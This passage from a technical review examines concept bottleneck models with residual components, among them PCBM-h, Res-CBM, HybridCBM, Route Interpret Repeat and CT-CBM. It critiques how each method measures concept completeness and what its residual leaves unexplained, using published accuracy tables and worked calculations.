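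On CUB, adding a second formula raised accuracy more with the seven attribute groups than with all 112 concepts. When the formulas were small neural networks, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 75.4% (19.3 points) with the seven groups and from 70.4% to 75.5% (5.1 points) with all 112 concepts. When the formulas were linear, the gains were 13.8 and 1.4 points. A second formula also makes the predictor more flexible, but flexibility alone explains little of the gain with the seven groups, since replacing the single linear formula with a single neural network added only 1.5 points. With two neural formulas, the two concept sets gave almost the same accuracy, so a user who saw only the final accuracy could not tell how incomplete the concepts were.

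### Larger and more relevant sets in post-hoc models

The post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from a frozen embedding. PCBM, the version without a residual, predicts from concept scores using a linear layer trained with the penalty α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂² on its weights w. With α = 0.99, this pushes most weights to zero, which makes the layer easier to read but also restricts it. PCBM-h adds the linear residual afterwards.

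They tried two kinds of concept set. For the first, they learned a vector for each of 170 visual concepts, such as "snow" or "stripes", from 50 pairs of labelled images. For the second, they looked up each class in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, and collected its parts, properties, materials and broader categories. "Whiskers" is one such concept for cats. The table gives mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, and percent accuracy for the other datasets.

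| Dataset | Concept set | Concepts alone | With residual | Gain | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170, labelled images | 77.7 | 87.1 | 9.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 206, ConceptNet | 83.3 | 87.4 | 4.1 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170, labelled images | 52.0 | 68.0 | 16.0 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 527, ConceptNet | 60.0 | 69.1 | 9.1 | 70.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | labelled images | 74.1 | 76.8 | 2.7 | 77.0 |
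| COCO-Stuff | 822, ConceptNet | 75.5 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 77.0 |

The residual added less with the larger concept set in every comparison. But the larger set replaced the smaller one instead of extending it, so the derivation does not apply directly. On CIFAR-10, the larger set had only 36 more concepts, yet the residual's gain fell by more than half. This is more likely because the larger set described the 10 classes, while the smaller set was a general vocabulary, than because of the added concepts.

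Yuksekgonul and colleagues froze the concept part before fitting the residual, so removing the residual from PCBM-h gives back the original PCBM. Comparing the two models' predicted labels therefore measures how much PCBM-h's predictions depend on the residual. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the labels mostly agreed where PCBM's confidence was high and differed where its confidence was low and its predictions were often wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 170 concepts, adding the residual raised accuracy by 16 points, so at least 16% of the labels must have changed.

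"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" also tested whether users could correct a model by editing its concept weights. In 10 scenarios, one class appeared with a misleading concept during training, such as tables that always came with a dog, but not during testing. Removing the weight on the misleading concept and rescaling the others raised PCBM's accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%. PCBM-h started at 65.7% but reached only 71.3%. Its residual had added 0.1 points before the edit, but probably still contained information about the misleading concept. In a second experiment with ConceptNet concepts, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, and the two models improved almost equally, by 9.9 and 9.4 points. A residual can therefore weaken an edit even when it adds almost no accuracy, but it doesn't always.

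### Why relevance matters more than number

Shang and colleagues compared concept sets in which each larger set extends the smaller one. Starting from the CIFAR-10 class names, they followed ConceptNet links for one, two and three steps, which gave 175, 383 and 1,058 concepts. Accuracy was 80.4%, 80.7% and 82.1%. Adding a residual to the smallest set raised accuracy to 87.6%, compared with 88.6% for the linear probe. Increasing the number of concepts sixfold added 1.6 points, while the residual added 7.1. On CIFAR-100, going from 440 to 1,175 concepts added 0.7 points, while adding a residual to the 440 concepts added 13.0.

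The term I(Y; D | C) explains why so many concepts can add so little. A concept reduces what is left for the residual only if it helps to distinguish the classes in a way the existing concepts don't. A word three links away from "truck" will often apply to several classes or repeat a closer word. In principle, four ideal yes-or-no concepts could identify all 10 classes, because they allow 16 combinations. *A Theoretical Design of Concept Sets* (Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) likewise selects informative, non-redundant concepts. On CIFAR-10 and a second dataset, its concept models were more accurate than models that used the embedding directly, especially with little training data. In such cases a residual may have nothing useful to add.

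In the comparison by Shang and colleagues, concept sets written for the task did much better than ConceptNet's. Label-free CBM reached 86.8% on CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts from a language model. LaBo, which also gets its concepts from a language model, reached 84.9% with 100 concepts, 86.7% with 200 and 87.5% with 300, so adding relevant concepts still helped. The comparison isn't quite fair, because LaBo's concepts average about 27 letters and ConceptNet's nine, so one LaBo concept can combine several simple ones.

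With 1,058 concepts, a linear layer could in principle match the probe, because the version of CLIP used here produces embeddings with 1,024 dimensions. It still fell 6.5 points short. One likely reason is that related words have nearly parallel vectors, so the useful information lies in small differences between scores. A linear layer can use those differences only by giving the scores large weights of opposite sign, which penalties on the weights discourage. A residual with direct access to the embedding doesn't have this problem.

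The number of concept vectors can matter a great deal even if the vectors are meaningless, provided they point in sufficiently different directions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and sets of named concepts did only slightly better than random sets of the same size. They also prove that if all embeddings lie in a subspace with m dimensions, the scores from m random vectors are enough to reconstruct the embeddings exactly, and m can be much smaller than the full embedding dimension.

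Concept scores can be wrong without lowering accuracy. In a test with synthetic shapes, Schmalwasser and colleagues learned the concept vectors from images that looked quite different from those in the task. The trained final layer still classified every shape correctly, but when they applied the true concept-to-class rule to the same scores, only 21% of the classifications were correct.

A shrinking residual gain may therefore mean only that the scores have become another encoding of the embedding. Researchers who add concepts round by round can check this by adding the same number of random vectors to a second copy of the model. If the gain falls just as fast in that copy, the meaning of the named concepts did not cause the drop.

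## What happened when residual vectors were turned into named concepts one by one?

Res-CBM, developed by Shang and colleagues, replaces one free vector with one named concept in each round until no free vectors are left. The residual therefore reaches zero after a fixed number of rounds, regardless of how good the new concepts are. Researchers need to test how much accuracy the model keeps without its residual and whether the new concepts match their names.

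On four of the six datasets with before-and-after figures, the new concepts recovered about 70% of the accuracy that the original set lacked. On bird species, they recovered 21%. Whether the new concepts match their names is much less certain, because each one is a trained vector that the method only pulls towards words.

### How Res-CBM works

The method needs two lists of words, called banks. The candidate bank supplies names for new concepts. Shang and colleagues built it from the nouns and adjectives in scene graphs, which list the objects in photographs and their attributes and relationships. They wanted simple words that CLIP would recognise, so they preferred "black" and "furry" to "black animal with fur". The base bank is the starting concept set. It combines a general concept library with words that ConceptNet links to the class names, and keeps only words that also appear in the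 candidate bank. For the hairstyle images in LAD, this gave 162 concepts.

Next to these concepts the model has D free vectors. Its output is

AWz + BUz

where AWz is the concept part, with class weights A, and BUz is the residual, with free vectors U and class weights B. Training goes through each batch of images twice. The concept pass adjusts A so that the concepts alone predict as well as possible. The residual pass then keeps A fixed and adjusts U and B to correct the remaining errors. Because A never adapts to the residual, weight can't drift from the concepts to the free vectors.

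Once the free vectors have settled, the discovery rounds begin. Each one runs as follows.

1. Create a new vector v by averaging the base concept vectors and adding random noise. Its starting weight for each class is its cosine similarity to the embedding of the class name.
2. Delete one free vector and its weights.
3. In the concept pass, adjust v, its weights and A, leaving the residual out of the prediction.
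4. In the residual pass, hold all of these fixed and adjust the remaining free vectors.
5. Keep v as a concept and start the next round.

The concept pass minimises

classification error + 0.1 · L_sim + a penalty on complex weights

where the similarity loss L_sim is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between v and the five words nearest to it in the candidate bank. The classification error moves v in whatever direction helps to separate the classes, and the similarity loss keeps it near words.

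According to the paper's equations, the free vectors have no influence on the concepts that replace them. The new vector doesn't start from the deleted one, the loss that trains it excludes the residual, and the residual pass can't change it. Running the same rounds without any free vectors should give the same final model, apart from chance, so the free vectors matter only because their number sets the number of rounds. Shang and colleagues suggest otherwise when they justify the small weight of 0.1 by saying that the free vectors have already made the classification error small, which would be true only if the residual were included in the prediction. If the equations are right, Res-CBM finds its concepts in the errors of the concept-only model, and nobody has translated the contents of the residual into words.

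### How much accuracy survived

The table gives accuracy in percent for the five parts of LAD and for CUB. "Before" is the base bank alone, and "after" is the same bank with 30 discovered concepts and no residual. The share of the gap closed is

(after − before) / (linear probe − before)

For the animals this is (89.79 − 78.97) / (94.32 − 78.97), or 70%. The last column is for a bottleneck model that learned its concepts from human attribute labels.

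| Dataset | Before | After | Linear probe | Gap closed | Points still missing | Learned from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD-A (animals) | 79.0 | 89.8 | 94.3 | 70% | 4.5 | 89.6 |
| LAD-E (electronics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 35% | 6.2 | 78.3 |
| LAD-F (fruit) | 43.6 | 66.2 | 73.9 | 75% | 7.7 | 55.4 |
| LAD-H (hairstyles) | 14.3 | 38.6 | 49.2 | 70% | 10.6 | 33.9 |
| LAD-V (vehicles) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 67% | 3.7 | 79.1 |
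| CUB (birds) | 59.9 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 21% | 9.7 | 65.1 |

Adding thirty concepts to base banks of 162 to 242 gained more than 20 points on fruit and hairstyles, which is a lot for so few concepts. In the vocabulary experiments on CIFAR-10, following ConceptNet links added nearly 900 concepts but gained less than two points. Res-CBM does better because it fits each new vector to the errors of the current model, whereas ConceptNet links depend only on the meaning of the class names.

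After the last round, the model still trails the linear probe by 3.7 to 10.6 points, depending on the dataset. A user who needed the probe's accuracy would have to add a residual back. On hairstyles, the final model closed 70% of the gap but reaches little more than three quarters of the probe's accuracy, because the base bank's accuracy was so low.

Electronics and vehicles began within two points of each other and have almost the same accuracy with a linear probe. After 30 rounds each, vehicles had gained 7.5 points and electronics only 3.4. The size of the initial gap therefore doesn't determine how much of it discovery can close. The candidate bank may contain better words for vehicles, or the information missing for electronics may need more directions, but the published results can't separate these explanations.

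Shang and colleagues blame the candidate bank for the CUB result, because its everyday words rarely capture the small differences between bird species. They suggest using a specialised bank for such datasets. CUB was also the only one of the six datasets on which the model that learned from labels did better than Res-CBM.

Res-CBM's higher accuracy on the other five does not mean that it found better concepts than people did. The model that learned from labels has to keep its scores close to the human annotations, while the new vectors in Res-CBM are adjusted mainly to reduce the classification error, so they are freer to carry useful information that no annotator described.

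The before-and-after comparison also lacks two controls. All the concept weights keep training during the 30 rounds, so some of the improvement may come from further training. The tables don't include results for the base bank with 30 free vectors that never received names. Those results would show how many of the points still missing would remain with 30 unnamed vectors, and how many were lost by pulling the vectors towards words.

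### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM reached 88.0% accuracy after 10 rounds, compared with 88.6% for the linear probe. On CIFAR-100, it reached 67.9% after 15 rounds, compared with 70.0%. The paper does not report accuracy for the base banks alone, so the share of the gap closed is unknown. Post-hoc models using ConceptNet concepts provide a rough substitute for that baseline, with 80.4% on CIFAR-10 using 175 concepts and 53.8% on CIFAR-100 using 440. Relative to these figures, Res-CBM closed 93% and 87% of the gap to the linear probe, but its own base banks contain different concepts and may have started higher or lower.

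Shang and colleagues stress that Res-CBM beat PCBM-h, which reached 87.6% and 66.8% in their tests. PCBM-h has a linear residual on the whole embedding, so it could also express the finished Res-CBM. Its lower accuracy must therefore come from how it was fitted, not from missing information. In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) obtained 69.9% from PCBM-h on CIFAR-100, two points above the published figure for Res-CBM. Since two implementations of PCBM-h differ by three points, the two-point gap between Res-CBM and the probe does not precisely measure the information that Res-CBM's concepts lack.

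With very little training data, Res-CBM did not trail the linear probe. Shang and colleagues trained both on one, two, four or eight labelled images per class, using a larger version of CLIP. On datasets of common objects, Res-CBM was more accurate than the probe in all four settings. On specialised subjects such as birds and flowers, it was ahead only with the fewest images, and the probe overtook it as the number grew. The words presumably provide prior knowledge that a classifier trained from scratch would need more examples to learn.

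### Why accuracy levelled off at about 15 vectors

Shang and colleagues attached different numbers of free vectors to Label-free CBM on CIFAR-10 to find out how many are useful. Accuracy rose with the number of vectors up to about 15, then levelled off.

The vectors in this test had no names, and no concept discovery followed, so the result does not show that the concept set lacked about 15 concepts. Label-free CBM also started at 86.8%, less than two points below the probe, which left little room for improvement.

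The number of classes also limits how much free vectors can add. A linear classifier for K classes has K weight vectors. Adding the same vector to all of them changes no prediction, so only K − 1 independent directions matter. With 10 classes, nine free vectors are enough in principle to correct a linear concept model in every way that a linear layer on the embedding could. Accuracy kept rising slightly beyond nine, probably because extra vectors make a good solution easier to find during training. Accuracy would level off in this range even if the concepts missed hundreds of describable properties of the images.

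By the same reasoning, the poor result on CUB may have a second cause. With 200 species, a full correction may need as many as 199 directions, and Res-CBM had 30, so even vectors without names might have left a sizeable gap. A better candidate bank would not fix that, but more rounds might. However, Shang and colleagues list computing time as a limitation, because the rounds have to run one after another.

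### How closely the vectors match their names

For a concept discovered on LAD, such as "nectar", the model compares an image with a trained vector somewhere near the word's embedding, although a reader would assume it uses the embedding itself. Neither the paper nor the supplement describes a step that replaces the trained vector with the word's embedding. Marcou and colleagues write that Res-CBM attempts to associate its residual directions with interpretable concepts, which is more accurate than the original abstract's claim that it converts them into concepts.

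How much this matters depends on the similarity between vector and word. If v and the word's embedding t both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is s, then

v · z = s (t · z) + √(1 − s²) (u · z)

where u is a direction at right angles to t that has no name. At a similarity of 0.9, the coefficients are 0.9 for the word and 0.44 for the unnamed direction. The unnamed part can still have a large effect if images differ more along u than along t. If they vary twice as much along u, and the two parts are uncorrelated, the unnamed direction accounts for nearly half of the variance in the concept's score. Training also has a reason to choose such a direction, because the classification error rewards anything that separates the classes.

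Shang and colleagues plot the average similarity between discovered vectors and their nearest words for several settings, but don't give the values in the text or tables. They report that a low weight on the similarity loss left the vectors very far from any word and also reduced accuracy, while a high weight moved them close to words that did little for classification. With 10 vectors, a weight of 0.1 was the best compromise.

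Using five neighbouring words makes an exact match even less likely. In the supplement, Shang and colleagues explain that a vector drawn to its single nearest word tended to stay there, so they averaged over several words and used the classification error to choose among them. But the average similarity is highest in the middle of the group. If five words have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, a vector that coincides with one of them has an average similarity of (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6, while a vector midway between all five has a similarity of 0.77 to each. The similarity loss is therefore 0.40 at a word and 0.23 at the midpoint, so it pushes the vector away from an exact match.

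A similarity of 0.77 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The new vector starts as the average of the words in the base bank, plus noise. If all the words in a large bank had a similarity of 0.5 with one another, that average would have a similarity of about √0.5, or 0.71, with each of them before any noise or training. Reports of similarity would be more useful if they also gave the starting value and the similarity to the second-nearest word, since a vector equally close to "nectar" and "pollen" has no clear name.

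The equations also don't prevent a repeated name. The candidate bank contains every word in the base bank, and the similarity loss doesn't exclude them. A discovered vector could therefore end up close to a word the model already has, and it would then contribute mainly through its difference from that word.

The paper's measure of efficiency does not account for this difference. Concept utilisation efficiency divides accuracy by the number of letters in the concept names, so fewer and shorter names give a higher value at the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM scored 2.54, compared with 0.63 for Label-free CBM. For a discovered concept named "nectar", the calculation counts only the letters in the name, even if much of the score comes from a direction that the word does not describe.

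### What happens when vectors need no names

Liu and colleagues criticise Res-CBM because it depends on its candidate bank and so cannot learn anything outside it. In their own model, HybridCBM, half of the concepts are written by a language model and the other half are trained vectors. After training, a second language model, trained to turn CLIP embeddings back into text, describes each vector.

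Their experiments show that accuracy depends little on whether a vector can be described. They trained the vectors first for classification alone and then with added losses that tie them to the images and names of particular classes, keep them distinct, and make them resemble the written concepts as a group. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to judge whether the descriptions belonged to one of the bird species in CUB and whether the descriptions fitted the images.

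| Concepts | Fits a species | Fits the image |
|---|---|---|
| Written, selected for relevance | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| Written, selected at random | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| Trained for classification alone | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Trained with all the losses | 32.8% | 46.2% |

Vectors trained only for classification had almost no describable content. Their average similarity to the class names was about zero, as it would be for random vectors. Yet the model containing them was 84.6% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the model trained with all the additional losses, so accuracy alone could not have shown whether the vectors were meaningful.

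The additional losses made the descriptions about as good as the written concepts, although the judges rejected more than half of the written concepts too. The losses also left the vectors closer to the species names than the written concepts were, with an average similarity of 40% compared with 19%. A vector that partly encodes "red-eyed vireo" helps to recognise that bird, but a description of the vector explains little because it nearly restates the answer.

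Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the trained vectors with real text. They generated captions for images from each class and used the captions as concepts. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.4% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100. This shows that replacing trained vectors with text can reduce accuracy, but the captions described sample images, not the vectors they replaced. The Res-CBM experiments don't include the equivalent test, which would be to replace each discovered vector with the embedding of its nearest word, refit the weights, and measure accuracy again. If the gains on LAD remained, the names would deserve much more trust.

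### The missing measurements between rounds

Shang and colleagues publish no per-round figures for the residual, such as the size of its weights or how many predictions change when it is switched off. Their tables compare only the beginning and end of the process, so it is unknown whether reliance on the residual fell steadily, dropped in the first few rounds, or stayed high until the last free vectors disappeared.

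The measurement would have needed little extra work, because in every batch the concept pass computes a prediction without the residual and the residual pass computes one with it. Counting the images on which the two predictions differ would have given the dependence on the residual for each round.

Such a curve would still be hard to interpret because each round both adds a concept and deletes a free vector. The added concept leaves less for the residual to correct, but deleting a vector also limits the corrections the residual can make, so dependence on it would probably fall even if the new concepts were useless. A fair test would keep all 30 free vectors through all 30 rounds and retrain them each time, so that only the added concepts could cause a decline.

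*Explain via Any Concept* (2024) comes closer to such a curve, with a method that uses the words' own embeddings. It starts from a trained classifier on an embedding space aligned with CLIP's. For each class c, it writes the classifier's weight vector v_c as a weighted sum of concept embeddings tᵢ plus a remainder:

v_c = Σᵢ αᵢ tᵢ + R_c

The remainder R_c is the residual. To find a missing concept, the method picks the word whose embedding has the largest absolute cosine similarity with R_c, subtracts the best multiple of that embedding, and repeats until R_c is small enough. A word with similarity s reduces the squared length of R_c by the fraction s². If every word had a similarity of 0.3, for example, it would take 25 words to reduce the squared length to a tenth of its original value.

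Here the vector and the name match exactly, but the name can still be misleading. For the yellow-breasted chat, the search proposed "tree" from one list of candidates and "melodious song" from another. A photograph can show a tree, though only as part of the bird's surroundings. It can't show a song, but the embedding of "melodious song" happened to point in a direction that helped rebuild the classifier.

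The paper does not report accuracy for each step of this search. It does report how well the classifier on CUB could be rebuilt from random samples of increasing size, drawn from a large set of bird descriptions. The full classifier was 83.3% accurate. Since the full classifier stays fixed, leaving out R_c amounts to switching off the residual. The share of predicted labels that change must be at least as large as the resulting drop in accuracy, and the last column gives this minimum.

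| Concepts used | Squared length of the residual | Accuracy without the residual | Labels that depend on the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 287.7 | 44.1% | at least 39.2% |
| 6% | 232.7 | 61.1% | at least 22.2% |
| 8% | 138.1 | 64.0% | at least 19.3% |
| 10% | 68.1 | 80.3% | at least 3.0% |
| 20% | 32.4 | 82.9% | at least 0.4% |

Each increase in the sample of concepts shrank the residual and raised the accuracy without it, but at different rates. Going from 6% to 8% of the concepts cut the residual's squared length by 41% and added three points of accuracy. The next step cut the squared length by about half and added 16 points. The size of the residual's weights is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy with the residual switched off.

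## What did other round-by-round methods leave unexplained?

Res-CBM always ends with an empty residual because each round deletes part of it. Other methods run until a test stops them, and that test determines much of what remains, which limits how well the remainder can show what the concepts miss. Only one of these methods has published results for the residual in every round, and it adds rules rather than concepts.

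### Rules for more and more of the examples

Ghosh and colleagues presented Route, Interpret, Repeat in 2023, a year before Res-CBM. Each round of the method adds an interpretable model, called an expert, for some of the examples that no earlier expert handles. The concept set never grows. It has 108 attributes for the birds in CUB and eight medical concepts for photographs of skin lesions. The experts receive only the concepts that a classifier can recognise from the embedding with a score of at least 70%.

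The method starts from a trained black-box network f₀. Round k runs as follows.

1. A selector, which is a small neural network, reads the concept scores c of each example and computes a probability πₖ(c) of sending it to the new expert.
2. The expert gₖ learns to reproduce the current black box's output from the concept scores, and expresses its predictions as logical rules.
3. The difference rₖ = fₖ₋₁ − gₖ is the residual. The last layers of the network learn to approximate it on the examples that remain, while the embedding stays frozen.
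4. The retrained network fₖ becomes the black box for the next round.

The selector and the expert train together. In round 3, an example's weight in their loss is π₃(c) · (1 − π₂(c)) · (1 − π₁(c)), so examples that earlier experts handle add little to the loss. If the first, second and third selectors give an example probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Different experts can use different rules for the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert relies on a solid belly pattern, another on a multicoloured back and a third on grey legs.

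Ghosh and colleagues stop for practical reasons when coverage reaches 90% or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. A new expert needs enough examples to learn from, and an inaccurate network is not a reliable model to copy.

The table gives accuracy for birds and animals and AUROC for the medical datasets, both in percent. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Scores in the "experts" column include only the test examples that the experts cover.

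| Dataset and network | Black box | Experts | Coverage | Experts and residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet | 88 | 86 | 90% | 84 |
| CUB, transformer | 92 | 91 | 95% | 90 |
| AwA2, ResNet | 89 | 87 | 91% | 86 |
| AwA2, transformer | 99 | 97 | 94% | 94 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 96 | 95 | 90% | 92 |
| Skin lesions, SIIM-ISIC | 85 | 84 | 94% | 82 |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | 91 | 87 | 98% | 86 |

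The residual network is left with only 2% to 10% of the examples, but any run that ends by the coverage rule leaves it about 10% at most. With a coverage threshold of 80%, the same concepts could have left it twice as many.

Ghosh and colleagues also set a minimum coverage for each expert. For the chest X-rays, the minimums were 60%, 20% and 15%, which add up to 95% of the training examples. On CUB, each of the six experts had to cover at least 20%, or 120% in total, yet 5% to 10% of the test images were left uncovered. The published formulas allow this because a selector's coverage includes examples that earlier experts already handle. Accepting such an example adds almost nothing to the loss because its weight is close to zero.

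The experts are also further behind the black box than they appear in the table, because the black box has to classify the difficult images too. On CUB with the ResNet, the experts were right on 86% of the 90% of images they covered, and overall accuracy was 84%. These figures imply that the residual network was right on about 66% of the remaining images, since 0.90 × 86 + 0.10 × 66 = 84. If the original black box did equally well on those images, its accuracy on the images the experts covered was (88 − 0.10 × 66) / 0.90 = 90.4%. The experts would then be about four points behind it instead of two. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded.

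### Which examples remained

After each round, Ghosh and colleagues also ran the original black box on the images left for the residual network. Its accuracy on them fell with each round, and by the end both the black box and the residual network classified the remaining images poorly.

Some of this decline follows from the design. A selector does best by choosing examples that its expert can handle, so the harder ones would remain with any concept set. The original black box's failures are more informative because it can use the whole embedding. If it also fails on an example, a missing concept is unlikely to be the main problem, and the photograph may be unclear or its label may be wrong.

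The best place to look for missing concepts is among the images that the black box classifies correctly but no expert covers. For these images, the embedding contains useful information that the rules don't capture. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many such images there are, so we can't work out from the size of the remainder how much conceptual information is missing.

Errors in recognizing concepts also make images difficult. On CUB images from the last two experts, which handle the hardest of the covered images, correcting 20 concept scores raised accuracy from 91% to 96%. A similar test could be useful for the residual network's images, because the selectors use concept scores and a correction might send an image back to an expert. If the expert then classified the image correctly, the concept set was sufficient and the original scores were wrong.

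Coverage counts an example as explained regardless of the length of its rule, even though the rule may be too long to follow. With the ResNet, an expert needed about 80 concepts on average to classify a rhinoceros auklet correctly, whereas with the transformer six were enough. The last ResNet expert used 105 concepts in all, nearly the entire set.

The residual network in Route, Interpret, Repeat also has a different purpose from the residual in PCBM-h, which trains on all the data to correct the concept model's mistakes. It handles only the examples that no expert covers and does not correct the experts' mistakes. PCBM-h was slightly more accurate than the experts and residual network together in six of the seven rows above, but its residual contributes to every prediction. Route, Interpret, Repeat gives up some accuracy to confine the residual to a known group of examples.

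*Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* applies the same loop to a network that had learned to recognise backgrounds instead of birds. In its training photographs, landbirds appeared in front of forests and waterbirds in front of water. The network recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but 67% of those on land, and an expert's rule for a misclassified waterbird contained "forest". After the researchers retrained the network to ignore backgrounds, the new rules no longer contained background concepts.

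The rules alone could not show that the residual network had stopped using backgrounds, because it still handled 9% of the images overall and apparently 13% in the group with the lowest accuracy. The embedding that the residual network shares with the experts gave better evidence. Classifiers could no longer recognise the background concepts from this embedding with 70% accuracy. This check covers all the images, but some background information could remain if accuracy was just below 70%.

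### How CT-CBM chooses concepts

CT-CBM adds named concepts to a text classifier and uses a residual layer to determine when there are enough. The published version, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025), differs from the preprint in its criterion for a complete concept set.

The method can build its own bank of candidate concepts. A language model with nine billion parameters lists the topics of each training text, and clustering merges similar ones. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" become part of "supernatural entities". Each candidate's vector v is the average embedding of the texts with the concept minus the average embedding of the texts without it.

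A candidate's score is its importance multiplied by its identifiability. Bhan and colleagues compute importance using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each coordinate of the embedding contributes to the classifier's output for the correct label. They take the absolute value of the dot product between these contributions and v, then average over the training texts. A concept is therefore important if the classifier relies on embedding directions that line up with it.

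Identifiability measures how well v alone can detect the concept. A text is counted as containing the concept if its dot product with v is above the median. Bhan and colleagues score these detections against the concept labels using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

The median threshold lowers the F1 scores of rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 5% of texts and v ranks all of those texts at the top. The detector marks half of all texts, so only one detection in ten is right. It finds every true case, but its F1 score is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18, whereas a concept that occurs in half of the texts could score 1. Concepts for unusual cases may therefore rank low, even though a residual might be most useful in those cases.

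Neither factor depends on the concepts already in the model or the errors that remain, so two concepts that overlap almost completely can both get high scores. To avoid choosing such pairs, Bhan and colleagues group concepts that tend to occur in the same texts and pick from different groups. AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, instead selects each concept for its fit to the current error. CT-CBM includes the residual during the search but does not use it to choose concepts.

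### When CT-CBM stops

The search begins with a small set of concepts, and at least 99% of the training texts have one or more of them. Each later round adds one concept per group. In every round, Bhan and colleagues train one model on the concepts alone and another with a linear residual layer on the embedding. They stop when the concept-only model reaches at least 95% of the other model's performance, and then remove the residual layer.

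The preprint version instead used the residual layer's share of the output, a rough measure of dependence. The published rule compares the performance of the residual model with that of a concept-only model, so it measures residual gain if the two are trained separately. Bhan and colleagues write that they train two variants, but also that they remove the layer from the model at the end. If the concept-only model is the residual model with its layer removed, the comparison measures the accuracy lost by removing the residual, which is a form of dependence.

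In either case, the rule allows some loss of accuracy. If the model with the residual is 91% accurate, the search can stop as soon as the concepts alone reach 86.5%. A tolerance of 1% would have required 90.1% and might have led to a larger concept set.

The table gives the final results in percent for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. This comparison used concept labels from C3M, a rival method with a more expensive labelling procedure.

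| Texts | Original classifier | Concepts alone | Number of concepts | Concept detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news articles) | 91.0 | 90.6 | 12 | 74.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.4 | 99.5 | 18 | 92.9 |
| Ledgar (contract clauses) | 95.6 | 96.1 | 13 | 80.2 |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 15 | 62.3 |
| Movie Genre (film synopses) | 91.7 | 92.7 | 14 | 84.5 |

On four of the five datasets, the concepts alone performed about as well as the original classifier or slightly better, well above the stopping rule's 95% threshold. If accuracy had risen gradually from a low starting point, the search would usually have stopped soon after passing that threshold. The starting set may already have met the condition on these datasets, so that few or no rounds followed, or a round that added several concepts may have raised accuracy sharply.

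Bhan and colleagues do not report the size of the starting set, the number of rounds, or completeness after each addition. The method must compute both models' performance in every round, so reporting completeness each time would have required no extra computation. Without those measurements, readers cannot tell whether the residual gain shrank during the search or was small from the beginning.

An ablation also suggests that the starting set of concepts largely determines the final set. When Bhan and colleagues chose the starting set without using groups, the final number of concepts rose from 12 to 19 on AG News, from 18 to 26 on DBpedia and from 14 to 24 on Movie Genre. Accuracy changed by less than a point.

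Choosing concepts by importance made little difference to accuracy either. Bhan and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random numbers and repeated the procedure 10 times. Average accuracy was 90.5% on AG News and 99.5% on DBpedia, practically the same as with the real scores. On Movie Genre it was 91.7%, one point lower. The number of concepts hardly changed. The importance score did help find concepts that the model could detect, especially on DBpedia, where F1 was 92.9% with it and 78.6% without.

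### What the final text models leave open

On Medical Abstracts, a weak residual model made an incomplete concept set look complete, which shows a problem with using that model as the reference. The search stopped even though the concepts alone reached only 90% of the original classifier's accuracy. The stopping rule compares their accuracy with the residual model's, which must have been no more than 56.7 / 0.95 = 59.7% if the stopping test gave results similar to the final test. That is three points below the original classifier, although the residual layer had access to the same embedding.

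Using more concepts did not solve the problem, since C3M also reached 56.7% on these texts with 57 concepts. Both methods used the same concept labels, so the bank may have lacked something important, or the training may have caused the problem.

With Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, CT-CBM was more accurate than the original classifier on all three datasets tested, reaching 91.1% on AG News compared with 85.7%. Concepts computed from a frozen embedding can't add information to it, so the original classifier must have made poor use of the information the embedding already contained. Matching or beating such a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a concept set is complete.

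The accuracy of the concept models may also come partly from leakage. With CT-CBM's own labels on AG News, concept detection fell to an F1 of 52.1%, but classification accuracy was 91.1%, slightly higher than with the better-detected concepts. The concept scores therefore seem to carry information about the news category that does not depend on detecting the concepts correctly. Training encourages this because it adjusts the scores to improve classification as well as to match the concept labels.

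In the preprint, Bhan and colleagues presented the residual connection as a remedy for leakage. The residual gives unnamed information a separate path, so training puts less pressure on the concept scores to encode it. But the final model has no residual. The remedy can help only if the final model's concept scores were trained alongside the residual, and even then, the model loses the information the residual absorbed. If the concept-only model is trained separately, its scores are under the usual pressure to encode unnamed information.

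Correcting four concepts per text raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News and from 92.7% to 94.0% on Movie Genre. There was little room for improvement, so these small gains don't show whether the model ignores its concepts. A test with deliberately wrong concept scores would be more informative.

### Learning concepts without a bank

In HybridCBM, Liu and colleagues address the same problem as Res-CBM, but they train all the learned vectors in a single run, alongside the written concepts, rather than in rounds. They object to Res-CBM's candidate bank and regard the usefulness of its residual structure as an open question.

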